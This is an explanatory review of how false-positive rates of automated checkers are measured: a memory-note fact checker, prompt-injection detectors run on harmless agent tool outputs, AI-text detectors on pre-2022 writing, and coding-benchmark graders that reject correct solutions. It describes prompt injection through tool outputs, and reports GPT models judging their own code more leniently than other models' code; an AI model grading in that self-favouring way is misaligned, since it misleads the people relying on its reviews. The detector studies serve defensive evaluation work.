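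Kwon's good result for negation came after three terms were added from the same collections as the test sentences, so the earlier recall of 88% is the fairer measure of how well the list transfers. Finding a negation cue is also easier than deciding what it negates. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, tested NegEx, a widely used set of rules for deciding whether a medical record affirms or denies a condition. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.3% on the test set published for it, but 62.3%, 82.1% and 71.3% on three other medical corpora.

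Missing cue words can't explain much of that fall. In all four corpora, the best signs of negation mostly involved the word "no" close to the medical term or grammatically linked to it. Wu and colleagues examined differences in the texts and in the annotators' instructions, such as whether "afebrile" (without fever) counts as a negation, but no single factor accounted for the results. An evaluation cited in *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* found that NegEx's precision ranged from 19% to 84% across sections of pathology reports. FACTWASH faces a similar difficulty because a "not" in the source matters only if it applies to the claim in the note.

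### Two defects that machine-written summaries exposed

The annotated sentences could test only the search for cues. To test the whole checker, Kwon needed sources paired with rewrites and labelled by someone else. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov had published such pairs in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021). Their dataset, FRANK, consists of news articles and summaries of them by programs that predate today's chatbots. Three annotators judged whether each summary sentence was faithful to the article and named any error.

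Kwon ran FACTWASH on 4,800 of these sentences. At first it blocked 65% of those that all three annotators had called clean, partly because of two defects that none of Kwon's own corpora had revealed.

One defect was that FACTWASH searched too much of the source. Suppose an article reads, "The council approved the bridge on Monday. It did not set an opening date," and a summary says, "The council approved the bridge." FACTWASH would match the summary to the article's first sentence, but its negation check also searched the neighbouring sentences, so it would find "not" and flag the summary for asserting something the article had denied. The attribution check had the same fault. Kwon confined both checks to the matched sentence. The hedge check still searches the neighbouring sentences because people often express doubt afterwards, as in "Alice has admin. Not sure though."

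The other defect was a gap in a word list. When a source attributes a claim, FACTWASH checks whether the rewrite has an attribution too. Its list for rewrites contained forms such as "says" but not the stem "say", so it wrongly flagged a summary with the words "german media say" as having lost its attribution.

After both repairs, FACTWASH blocked 37.5% of the clean sentences. Its precision on Kwon's real notes also rose, from 68% to 73%, and recall stayed at 95%, so the defects had been causing false alarms in its intended use too. Hand-written examples could miss these defects because a source of one or two sentences has few neighbouring sentences for the checker to misread, and an example about a single speaker will use "says" rather than "say".

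Kwon made the repairs after seeing these sentences, so the 37.5% no longer comes from a held-out corpus. But both repairs are general rather than exceptions for particular sentences, so they would probably also help on other summaries.

The bigger problem with the 37.5% is that FRANK's annotators judged whether a sentence agreed with the article, whereas FACTWASH checks whether a claim has kept its standing, such as its attribution to a source. A news summary that drops "according to the AP" can still be a good summary, and the annotators would call it clean, but a memory note that drops those words has lost what FACTWASH is meant to protect. Some of the flags on clean sentences are therefore correct by FACTWASH's own rule, and counting them as false positives overstates its false-positive rate. Someone would have to read the flagged sentences and apply that rule to find out how many are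 correct.

Kwon also points out that most errors in FRANK are hallucinations, statements that the article does not support. This explains why FACTWASH misses many of the errors, but not why it flags clean sentences. The FRANK category closest to what FACTWASH checks is what Pagnoni and colleagues call a circumstance error, a mistake about details such as time, place, manner or degree of certainty. It matches only partly, because FACTWASH has no check for a wrong place. After the repairs, circumstance errors were 1.59 times as common among flagged sentences as overall, up from 1.25 times before.

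Borrowed labels can also be incomplete. Newell and colleagues reannotated 56 articles from an older attribution corpus and found that its annotators had missed most of the attributions, particularly those with less common cues. On such a corpus, a checker's correct detection counts as a false positive if the annotators missed that attribution.

FACTWASH had a precision of zero on 6,383 clinical sentences from BioScope because the public version of the file had an asterisk in place of every word. Kwon discovered this after finding the result suspiciously clean, and left BioScope out of the results.

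### Why precision was 0.73 on one set of notes and 0.34 on another

Kwon measured the precision of 0.73 on 109 real notes, called the calibration corpus, which were also used to set the similarity threshold for matching sentences. For a less favourable test, Kwon used the public archive of Enron emails. Kwon chose threads with quoted or forwarded messages, because choosing them by their hedging words would have favoured the checker's lists. A language model with a generic prompt then extracted 1,415 notes from the threads. FACTWASH flagged 406 of them and passed 1,009.

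Kwon drew samples from both groups, mixed them and labelled 101 notes by whether each would mislead a later reader, without knowing which ones the checker had flagged. Of the 94 usable notes, 47 had a flag, and about 16 of those were misleading, a precision of 0.34.

The table uses the published figures to give a fuller comparison. The email column weights the labelled notes by the sizes of the flagged and unflagged groups, and the calibration column uses the 44 real notes on which Kwon compared FACTWASH with the language models.

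| | Calibration notes | Email notes |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of bad notes | 45% | 29% |
| Recall | 95% | 33% |
| False-positive rate | 29% | 27% |
| Precision | 73% | 34% |

FACTWASH's false-positive rate was nearly the same on both corpora, but the email notes had far fewer of the errors it checks for. Of the 29 bad email notes, 27 contained a claim that was wrong, invented or inferred, and only two had lost a hedge, an attribution or something else that FACTWASH checks for. One note stated that "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the email's sender had only asked Lynn and Steve whether logistics could build a report.

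Kwon attributes the low precision mostly to the base rate. That is right if the base rate means the prevalence of lost hedges and attributions. If it means the prevalence of bad notes of any kind, its fall from 45% to 29% would by itself have lowered precision only to about 58%. The rest of the drop came from the fall in recall, because most of the bad notes had faults the checker doesn't look for.

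Even 0.34 overstates how well FACTWASH did. At most two of the 47 flagged notes (about 4%) were bad for a reason it checks. The other bad notes among the 47 counted as correct flags only by coincidence, because FACTWASH had flagged a missing cue and the labeller had objected to an invented fact.

In conversations full of hearsay, 11 of 20 bad notes (55%) had lost the standing of a claim, compared with 7% in the email. Kwon constructed those conversations to contain hearsay, so 55% is an upper bound for that setting, not an estimate for ordinary talk. Kwon also labelled them under a different procedure. The direction of the difference is still convincing, so a team considering FACTWASH should first find out whether its own notes lose hedges and attributions.

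Kwon also ran the checker on notes that mem0, a widely available memory system, wrote from fifteen short sources. It flagged five of the eight notes that came from hearsay and one of the five that came from confident statements. The flag on the confident statement was a false positive. The source had cited "the IAM system of record", meaning the official register of access rights, and the word "record" was on the checker's list of attribution cues.

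An optional detector that uses a language model to find invented content flagged 8 of the 13 notes. In five of these, mem0 had only replaced a word such as "yesterday" with the date. Kwon identifies these replacements as the detector's main type of false positive.

One person, who also wrote the checker, labelled all the real notes and emails. To measure how stable the email labels were, Kwon labelled 40 of the notes a second time without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 28 notes, a kappa of 0.47, where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement. Kwon was stricter the second time, labelling six notes bad that had first been accepted and making the opposite change only twice. By that stricter standard, the precision on email would probably be higher than 0.34.

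The samples are also small. Seven false alarms in 24 acceptable notes are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 15% to 49%, so the close match with the email figure may be partly luck. The work is a preprint and covers only English, and at the time no outside user had tried the checker on their own memory store.

A follow-up, *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026), shows how easily an error in the scoring could persist. Kwon tested whether doubt about a claim survives better in a note when it has its own labelled field than when it is a remark in brackets. With ten home-made claims, all about office work, the labelled field had an advantage of 3.7 points on each of two models, too small to distinguish from zero. With sixty claims of seven kinds, the advantage was 15.8 and 15.3 points on the same models. Kwon had drawn two wrong conclusions from the first ten claims, including that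 the effect depended on the model family.

The program that scored the notes also had a bug. It required replies from the judging model to follow a strict format, and the model broke that format when a note contained two expressions of doubt. The program then recorded that no doubt had survived, although these notes were the clearest cases of surviving doubt. Bracketed remarks led to more malformed replies than labelled fields did, so the bug inflated the fields' measured advantage. After the bug was fixed, the same experiment showed an advantage of 4.0 points instead of 9.3.

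## Detectors run on harmless text that was collected for other purposes

Much of the doubt about FACTWASH's false-positive rate came from the labels. A developer can avoid labelling by choosing text whose origin rules out a violation. If a detector looks for machine-written prose, a web page saved in 2019 is almost certainly acceptable, so a flag on it counts as a false positive. The false-positive rate is then the share of texts flagged.

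This makes it practical to test a detector on thousands or even millions of held-out texts. Like a suite of harmless fixtures, these texts cannot measure recall. The method also suits only rules whose violations require something that the text's origin excludes, such as an attacker or a language model. The text has to resemble what the checker will read in use as well as being certainly harmless, so the method would not help much with the invented rule about passing tests. A nineteenth-century novel contains no false claims by a coding agent, so any flag on it would be wrong, but novels hardly ever mention tests.

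Most of the detectors below run on text such as tool results, web pages or essays, rather than a model's answers to users. Their false alarms are counted the same way, and the studies show how well a rate measured on one kind of text holds for another.

### Tool outputs replayed without a model

An agent that reads email or web pages through tools may come across instructions that an attacker put there, which is called prompt injection. Some operators therefore run a detector on every tool output before the agent reads it. If the detector flags an output, the system drops it or stops the task, so a false positive can prevent the agent from completing the user's task.

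In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured how often fifteen such detectors flag harmless tool outputs. The outputs came from AgentDojo and τ-bench, two benchmarks that test agents on simulated tasks. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task, so Liu could run those calls with an ordinary program instead of a language model. Everything the tools returned was harmless because nobody had planted instructions in the simulated data.

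AgentDojo yielded 339 outputs from 97 tasks involving office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. τ-bench yielded 1,533 outputs from 675 customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline. For comparison, Liu also ran the detectors on 7,504 passages of ordinary text, split about equally among business emails, educational web pages and README files, which introduce software projects.

The table gives false-positive rates for ten of the detectors at their default settings.

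| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo outputs | τ-bench outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 99.9% | 78.5% | 93.1% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 18.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Sheltron | 12.0% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 1.6% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
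| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

False-positive rates on tool outputs range from zero to over 90%, and Liu had already left out two detectors that flagged every README passage. The flagged outputs contain no instructions. PIGuard gave one of them, a short message confirming a password change, the highest possible injection score.

The false-positive rate is higher when counted per task. ProtectAI v2 flagged at least one output in 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks and 80.3% of the τ-bench tasks, so an operator who stopped the agent at every flag would interrupt most of its harmless tasks.

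Liu used Kendall's tau to compare how detectors rank by false-positive rate on AgentDojo and τ-bench. Tau compares every pair of detectors. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order on both benchmarks, 0 if as many pairs are in the same order as in opposite orders, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Here it was 0.67. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs, and by the published rates 98 of these have no tie on either benchmark. In 83 of the 98, the same detector has the higher false-positive rate on both benchmarks, and in the other 15 the order is reversed. This is fairly strong agreement, since the benchmarks have different authors, tools and data formats.

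The detectors' ranking is more stable than their false-positive rates. Prismor flagged about one in fifteen harmless outputs on AgentDojo but nearly one in two on τ-bench, while Prompt Guard 1's rate fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. Either benchmark would therefore help a team choose between detectors, but neither would let it predict how many false alarms to expect. Liu likewise expects the ranking to carry over to real use better than the absolute rates, because real tool outputs are messier than simulated ones.

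This method still depends on correct labels. For a separate test of recall, Liu planted attacks in the simulated data and at first found the affected outputs by searching for each attack's exact words. AgentDojo wraps long text across lines, so the search wrongly labelled every output containing one particular attack as harmless. A detector that caught those attacks would have seemed to raise false alarms. Liu then compared each output with the output of the same call in the clean data and treated any difference as a sign of injection.

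### Why ordinary text predicted neither benchmark

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of the web pages and 1.2% of the emails, but 30.1% of the AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of the τ-bench outputs. A team that tested it only on web pages and emails would have thought it safe to deploy. Ordinary text can also make a detector look worse than it is. Qualifire's Sentinel flagged 18.2% of the ordinary passages but almost none of the tool outputs.

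Liu concludes that false positives on ordinary text do not predict those on tool outputs. The published rates are weakly related, though, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.34 for AgentDojo and 0.35 for τ-bench. For AgentDojo, 68 pairs of detectors rank in the same order on both kinds of text and 33 rank in the opposite order. With only fifteen detectors, a relation this weak could be due to chance, and even if it is real, it is too weak to guide the choice of a detector.

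The most likely reason is form. A tool output is mostly field names, brackets and short values, with few full sentences. Liu tested this by changing the form of harmless text and leaving the content alone:

| Detector and text | Change | False-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, README files | Markup removed | 24.6% | 5.6% |
| ProtectAI v2, README files | Markup removed | 9.8% | 4.2% |
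| PIGuard, AgentDojo outputs | Field names removed | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Sheltron, AgentDojo outputs | Declared as "tool result" instead of "other" | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| Sheltron, τ-bench outputs | Declared as "tool result" instead of "other" | 85.6% | 4.4% |

The third row starts at 20.0% because it uses a different set of AgentDojo outputs from the earlier table. PIGuard still caught about the same share of injections with the field names removed, 74.3% compared with 73.1%, so removing them had not made it less sensitive. The last two rows show that a false-positive rate can also depend on something outside the text. Sheltron accepts a tag for the text's source, and on τ-bench the wrong tag multiplied its false alarms by nearly twenty.

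PIGuard's results also show that text collected by other people can end up in a detector's training data. On a third benchmark, BIPIA, which consists of emails, tables and code answers, PIGuard flagged only 0.2% of 1,200 harmless documents. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA documents, including 31% of the benchmark's clean emails and 22% of its clean code texts. The 0.2% rate was therefore measured partly on documents PIGuard was trained on, and the rest closely resemble them. Users usually cannot check for this overlap, because only two of the fifteen detectors came with enough information about their training data.

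Liu advises choosing a detector trained on inputs like those it will screen. The false-positive rates only partly support this. Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender, Qualifire Sentinel and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 stayed below 1% on both agent benchmarks, but of these five, only Horizon-Labs has developers who say they trained it on agent inputs. Sheltron's developers say the same about their detector, yet it flagged 10.6% and 4.4% of the harmless outputs. Training on similar text may help, but it does not replace measuring the rate.

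### The same text with and without a wrapper

The effect of form is even easier to see when a collection contains the same texts in two forms. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own detector, CASCADE, which screens text for systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools. Their corpus has 5,000 texts, of which 1,521 are labelled harmless. About two thirds of the texts are inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate a tool call, and nearly all of these also appear in the corpus without a wrapper.

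The wrapper for harmless texts is 96 characters long. It contains an introduction to a request to summarize a text and a statement that the tool has gathered the context, followed by the original request. Using it produced 747 pairs of harmless texts that differ only in the wrapper.

| Component | Flagged alone | Flagged in the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule engine | 5.76% | 5.76% |
| Rule module inside CASCADE | 6.02% | 100% |
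| CASCADE as a whole, without its optional language model | 21.15% | 3.21% |

The wrapper made no difference to the first component and caused the second to flag everything. But it removed most of the false positives from CASCADE as a whole, because the later stages overruled the rule module. Each pair contained the same request with and without the wrapper. CASCADE flagged only the bare version in 139 pairs and only the wrapped version in five.

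One cause is that a CASCADE guard meant to search outputs for words such as "password" instead received the first 100 characters of the input in these runs. It blocked a question about resetting a forgotten password, for example. In a wrapped text, the wrapper takes up nearly all of those 100 characters, so the guard never reaches the question. This accounts for 22 of the 139 pairs.

The other 117 are harder to explain, but the way the corpus was built is probably a factor. Whoever expanded it put harmless texts only in the neutral wrapper and malicious texts only in four others, which contain attack phrases such as "hidden instruction". A rule that looked only for those four wrappers would catch 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false positives. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş developed CASCADE on this same corpus, so they could not have noticed if it was responding to the wrapper instead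 of the request.

The wrapped copies also lowered CASCADE's overall false-positive rate from 19.90% to 11.70%. The first figure is the rate on the 774 unwrapped harmless texts alone, and the second includes the 747 wrapped copies, which contained no new requests and had a rate of 3.21%.

None of these percentages estimates how CASCADE would do on new text. The developers count every referral to a human reviewer as a flag, and the overall rate is 1.51% if only outright blocks count. They also took their labels from the original collections, and one of the eight supposed false positives they read was actually a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls. These problems affect the comparison within pairs much less, because both copies of a text have the same label and are counted the same way.

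### Web pages and essays from before ChatGPT

For detectors of machine-written text, a text's age can be evidence that it is human-written and therefore harmless, because few people used language models for writing before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used older web pages to check the detectors they used to estimate how much of the web is machine-written. They drew 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly saves copies of web pages. Their main detector was the open version of Pangram, a trained classifier. For English, they set its threshold to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark, then ran it on pages from 30 crawls made before 2022.

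The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. Without the old pages, a researcher who trusted the 1% figure could have taken those flags as evidence that over a quarter of bilingual pages were machine-written before ChatGPT existed.

Some of the flags could have been correct, because earlier models such as GPT-2 were already producing a little web text. Visokay and colleagues checked this by running Pangram 4, the company's commercial detector, on a random sample of 20,100 of the old pages. The open version flagged 1,593 of them (7.9%). Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593. If many of the 1,593 pages had been machine-written, Pangram 4 should have caught some of them, so the open version's flags were almost certainly errors.

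The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to templates, the layout and wording that a site repeats from page to page. Language probably mattered too, since Visokay and colleagues ran bilingual pages through the English detector with the English threshold. The rates do not show how much templates and language each contributed. Pages in other languages were a further problem, because 55.5% of those without any English were in languages that none of the validation texts covered.

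On English and bilingual pages they also ran Binoculars, which instead measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Its false positives were nearly independent of those of the open Pangram model. Of 1.77 million old pages, 5,278 were flagged by both detectors, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Counting a page as machine-written only when both detectors flagged it would give a false-positive rate of about 0.3%, but it would also lower recall.

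Detectors had much lower false-positive rates on old admissions essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to a master's programme in public policy in the United States. Each applicant submitted at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. The researchers treated the essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written, including those for the 2022 deadline, which fell one day after ChatGPT's release. They tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, which can each label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed". The table shows the range of false-positive rates over the three years.

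| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with at least one flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Pangram's false-positive rate could thus be less than 0.1% or as high as 11.9%, depending on whether "mixed" counts as a flag and whether the rate is calculated per essay or per person. Pangram labeled 2.8% of the essays written in 2022 "AI" or "mixed", and 11.9% of applicants had at least one essay with either label. With five essays per applicant and independent errors, the formula for repeated checks gives a per-applicant rate of 13.2%.

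For their main analysis, the researchers kept only the two strictest definitions because these flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average. That was sensible for a study of individual applicants. But they used the old essays to help select the definitions, so the averages of 0.8% and 0.3% are not quite independent measurements. The bias is probably small because the other definitions were far from the 1% limit.

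Some labels also depended on material around the essay that the applicant had not written as part of it. The researchers removed headers, essay questions and leftover formatting marks before running the detectors, which changed the label of 1,015 essays, or 2.7% of the total. In 865 cases, the label changed from AI to non-AI. These figures cover all six years, so some of the original labels may have been correct.

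Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who took an English test, although earlier research had reported a bias against non-native writers. The essays were all in English, so this result does not conflict with the high rate on bilingual web pages.

Differences in both the text and the detectors may explain the gap between essays and web pages. The essays are connected prose of moderate length with the formatting removed, which makes them easier than a page built from a template. Pangram's commercial detector flagged almost nothing in either collection, while the open version did poorly on the web pages. The benchmark threshold of 1% did not reveal this weakness, which appeared only when the researchers tested the detector on web text.

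### Human text and model text

A developer who wants to test a checker of model output on old human writing also needs to know whether it matters if a human or a model wrote the text. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compared a simple Italian detector's results on human and model writing. Epanorthosis is a rhetorical figure in which a speaker corrects a statement, often by replacing it with a stronger one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The detector looks for the Italian equivalent of "not X but Y". The same words occur in plain contrasts, such as "he did not call but he wrote", and flags on those are false positives.

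Boggia ran the detector on 206 passages of about 150 words each. Human speech and writing, including novels, news articles and academic philosophy, supplied 180 of them, and language models wrote the other 26. People use the figure too, so the human passages could contain it, and two annotators had to judge them. The annotators often disagreed at first, with a kappa of only 0.35, and settled their differences by discussing each case.

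Precision was 0.82 on the model-written passages and 0.17 on the human ones. Boggia concludes that the detector is most reliable on model text. The counts behind those figures, worked out from the published precision and totals, show what changed:

| | Model-written passages | Human passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | 26 | 180 |
| Flags | 22 | 29 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 5 |
| False flags | 4 | 24 |
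| Precision | 82% | 17% |
| False flags per 100 passages | 15 | 13 |

The detector raised false alarms about equally often on both kinds of text. As with the share-price detector, the difference came mainly from the pool of text. Precision fell because the human passages contained much less to find, with about 3 correct flags per 100 passages, compared with 69 per 100 in the model-written ones. Four false flags on 26 passages are too few to show that the false-alarm rates are equal, but these counts give no evidence that human text caused more false alarms.

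The human passages would therefore have given a reasonable idea of how many false alarms to expect, but a poor one of the detector's precision on model output. This is encouraging for a developer who has only human text, although the evidence comes from one rule and a small sample.

### Form, genre, language and source

Of the four ways test text can resemble the text a checker will read, form has the best evidence. Liu removed markup and field names, and Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same request with and without a wrapper. In both cases the false-positive rate changed severalfold although the content stayed the same. The comparisons by genre and language don't control for form. Bilingual pages differ from English ones in layout as well as language, and emails differ from README files in markup as well as subject. When Liu stripped the markup from the README files, ProtectAI v2's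 rate fell from 9.8% to 4.2%, much closer to its 1.2% on emails, so part of the apparent effect of genre is an effect of form.

Language still deserves a separate check because the gap between 4.5% and 28.5% is large, whatever its cause. The evidence for an effect on false alarms is weakest for whether a person or a model wrote the text. This can matter indirectly, since models tend to produce headings, bullet points and code blocks that old emails and novels lack.

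A developer can easily test whether format affects a checker's false-positive rate. Suppose the checker will read answers with headings and code blocks, but the only text known to be harmless is a collection of old emails. The developer can run the checker on the original emails and again on copies formatted like the model's answers. If the two rates differ, the rate on the original emails is not a usable estimate for the answers. Matching rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because reformatting an email does not turn it into an answer about code. CASCADE's wrapper also shows that a new format can lower the rate as well as raise it, so plain text does not necessarily give the lowest rate.

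Several dissimilar collections give better evidence than one large one. Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate stayed below 1% on prose and on the tool outputs of two unrelated benchmarks. This is a stronger reason to expect few false alarms on a new kind of text than ProtectAI v2's low rate on thousands of emails and web pages. Each collection needs its own rate because averaging them would hide the differences, as it did for CASCADE.

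## Automatic graders that reject correct answers

A coding benchmark's test suite is also an output checker. It runs a model's code and flags it as wrong if a test fails. A false positive here is a correct solution that fails, although papers on graders usually call this a false negative. Programmers tend to write the suite alongside one reference solution, much as developers write fixtures alongside rules, so the fact that the reference solution passes is no evidence that the suite accepts correct solutions written by anyone else.

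Code can be wrong whatever its source, so someone has to read the solutions a grader rejected, or run them through a second grader, to find the first grader's false positives.

### A correct fix that fails

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the code from before the developers resolved it. The grader runs the tests that the developers submitted with their fix, plus older tests that should still pass. The model is not shown these tests, and its code must pass all of them.

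OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a faulty task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task concerns pyreverse, a Pylint tool that draws class diagrams.

1. The issue reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what type a value should have. It gives a short example and asks for something like "a : String" in the output.
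2. The Pylint developers fixed this and wrote a new function called `get_annotation` along the way. The issue does not mention that name.
3. Their test file imports `get_annotation` from a particular module.
4. Suppose a model handles type hints inside an existing function instead, and pyreverse then produces the right output. When the grader loads the test file, Python cannot find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error.
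5. None of the tests in that file runs, and the grader records a failure.

The developers needed their tests only to check their own change. The tests failed before the fix and passed after it, so the developers had no reason to notice the problem.

A task from the mathematics library SymPy fails correct solutions for a different reason. The developers had fixed three faults in one function with a single change, and the tests for that change check all three. The benchmark's builders paired those tests with an issue that describes only one of the faults, so models often fixed that fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

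### OpenAI's two audits

Both tasks belong to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks meant to exclude such faults. Three experts reviewed each candidate task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. For the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

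The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model fail more often, so choosing tasks by failure also selects for faulty tests. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, so if the reviewers were right, the rate for the full set of 500 is at least 16.4%. o3 solved the other 362 tasks consistently, so their tests accept at least one solution, but they may still reject other correct ones. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise treats the audit as evidence of how graders fail rather than how often they fail.

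OpenAI describes all 59.4% as having tests that reject working solutions. In its breakdown, the tests for 35.5% of the audited tasks require particular implementation details, as in the Pylint case. The tests for another 18.8% check for functions that the task does not ask for, as in the SymPy case. Both kinds of test can reject a solution that does everything the task asks, but the breakdown lists the remaining 5.1% only as having miscellaneous problems.

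OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and in July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined all 731 public tasks and marked 286 as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

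Some of these faults have the opposite effect, because tests with low coverage let incomplete solutions pass. The agents judged low coverage to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers judged it to be the main fault in 9.4%. Subtracting these tasks leaves 23.3% and 24.7%, so the two reviews differ much less about the faults that can fail a correct solution, which are overly strict tests, prompts that omit a requirement, and prompts that point to the wrong behaviour. The subtraction is approximate because a task can have several faults. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not marked. In the LessWrong discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, someone who independently audited the whole set estimates that 15–24% of its tasks are unsolvable.

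All these figures count tasks, whereas a false-positive rate is the share of correct solutions that are rejected. A strict test may reject one correct solution in ten or nearly all of them, and measuring that share requires running the test on many correct solutions.

### Suites run on other people's solutions

Lu, Wang and colleagues (*SWEPatchTest*, 2026) collected 82,579 patches (proposed code changes) that coding agents had written for 619 tasks. They counted the 27,749 that passed the official tests as correct and the rest as wrong. Other agents then wrote their own test suite for each task, and the researchers ran every suite on all of that task's patches.

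| Model that wrote the suites | Suites that fail the old code and pass the reference fix | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% |

The first column shows the usual test of a suite, which is too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol's suites met that standard on 59.3% of tasks but accepted every correct patch on only 28.6%. So on at least 30.7% of tasks, its suite accepted the reference fix but failed to accept at least one other correct patch. The corresponding figure for Claude Opus 5 is 36.8%. A few of these cases may be runs with no clear result, which Lu and colleagues count as neither acceptance nor rejection.

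One of GPT-5.6 Sol's test suites covered a bug that stopped the web server Caddy from starting when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. The suite accepted the reference fix but only 49.1% of the correct patches. Among other things, it required an error message when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests call for. The suite also ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. Order isn't mentioned in the issue, so the official tests may have rejected a correct solution.

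Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had four models write test suites from specifications alone. The specifications came from the histories of 140 Python projects, and each model wrote eight suites for one request per project. The researchers then ran the suites on the developers' implementations, which pass all the developers' tests.

| Model that wrote the suites | Suites passing the correct implementation | Suites failing a wrong implementation | Projects with a wrong implementation |
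|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

Between 11% and 24% of the suites would not run. The first column may count these as failures, but even if it counts all of them, only about 40–63% of the suites that did run accepted the correct implementation. The figures for wrong implementations are much less certain because they come from few projects.

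In another experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, ten models reviewed finished code without being told who had written it. The three GPT models rejected 14–34% of their own correct implementations but 45–61% of those by other models. They were also more lenient towards their own wrong code. A model that tests a grader only on its own solutions will therefore probably underestimate the grader's false-positive rate.

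### Graders that accept nothing

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models each write a grading program for every one of 222 tasks. The tasks cover more than code, and some require the right tool calls or the right changes in a simulated environment, such as a shop's order system. The researchers ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including 1,566 valid solutions, many of which differ from the reference in wording or method.

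Every model's graders were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. On average, they accepted 79.2% of valid solutions in tool-call tasks, 40.2% in code tasks and 27.7% in tasks about the state of an environment. Some graders crashed or returned no verdict, but every model's graders explicitly rejected most of the valid solutions they did not accept.

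Most of these rejections came from graders that rejected everything. In detailed records for nine models, such graders produced 87.9–96.0% of the false rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 graders, depending on the settings, rejected every case and produced 93.3–95.5% of the false rejections. The failures were concentrated in about a third of the tasks. If each task has equal weight, these counts imply a false-positive rate of 32–36% overall but only about 2–4% among the remaining graders, and very few individual graders have a rate near the overall average.

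A grader that rejects everything catches every invalid solution, so a test suite containing only invalid solutions cannot expose it. Adding one valid solution might, depending on who wrote it. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty graders written by GPT-6 Astra. The agent submitted eight of them without ever getting a valid solution to pass. In one of these, for a banking task, the agent left a harmless query about past disputes off the list of permitted tools. The grader rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query.

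The other eight graders had passed the agent's own tests. Two of them, for a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected changes in a directory that the task allowed solutions to change. The agent's trial solutions changed files elsewhere and passed, but all four hidden valid solutions failed. More trial solutions of the same kind would also have passed. The researchers chose these 16 graders to explain failures, so the even split does not show how common each cause is.

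### Effects on scores and training

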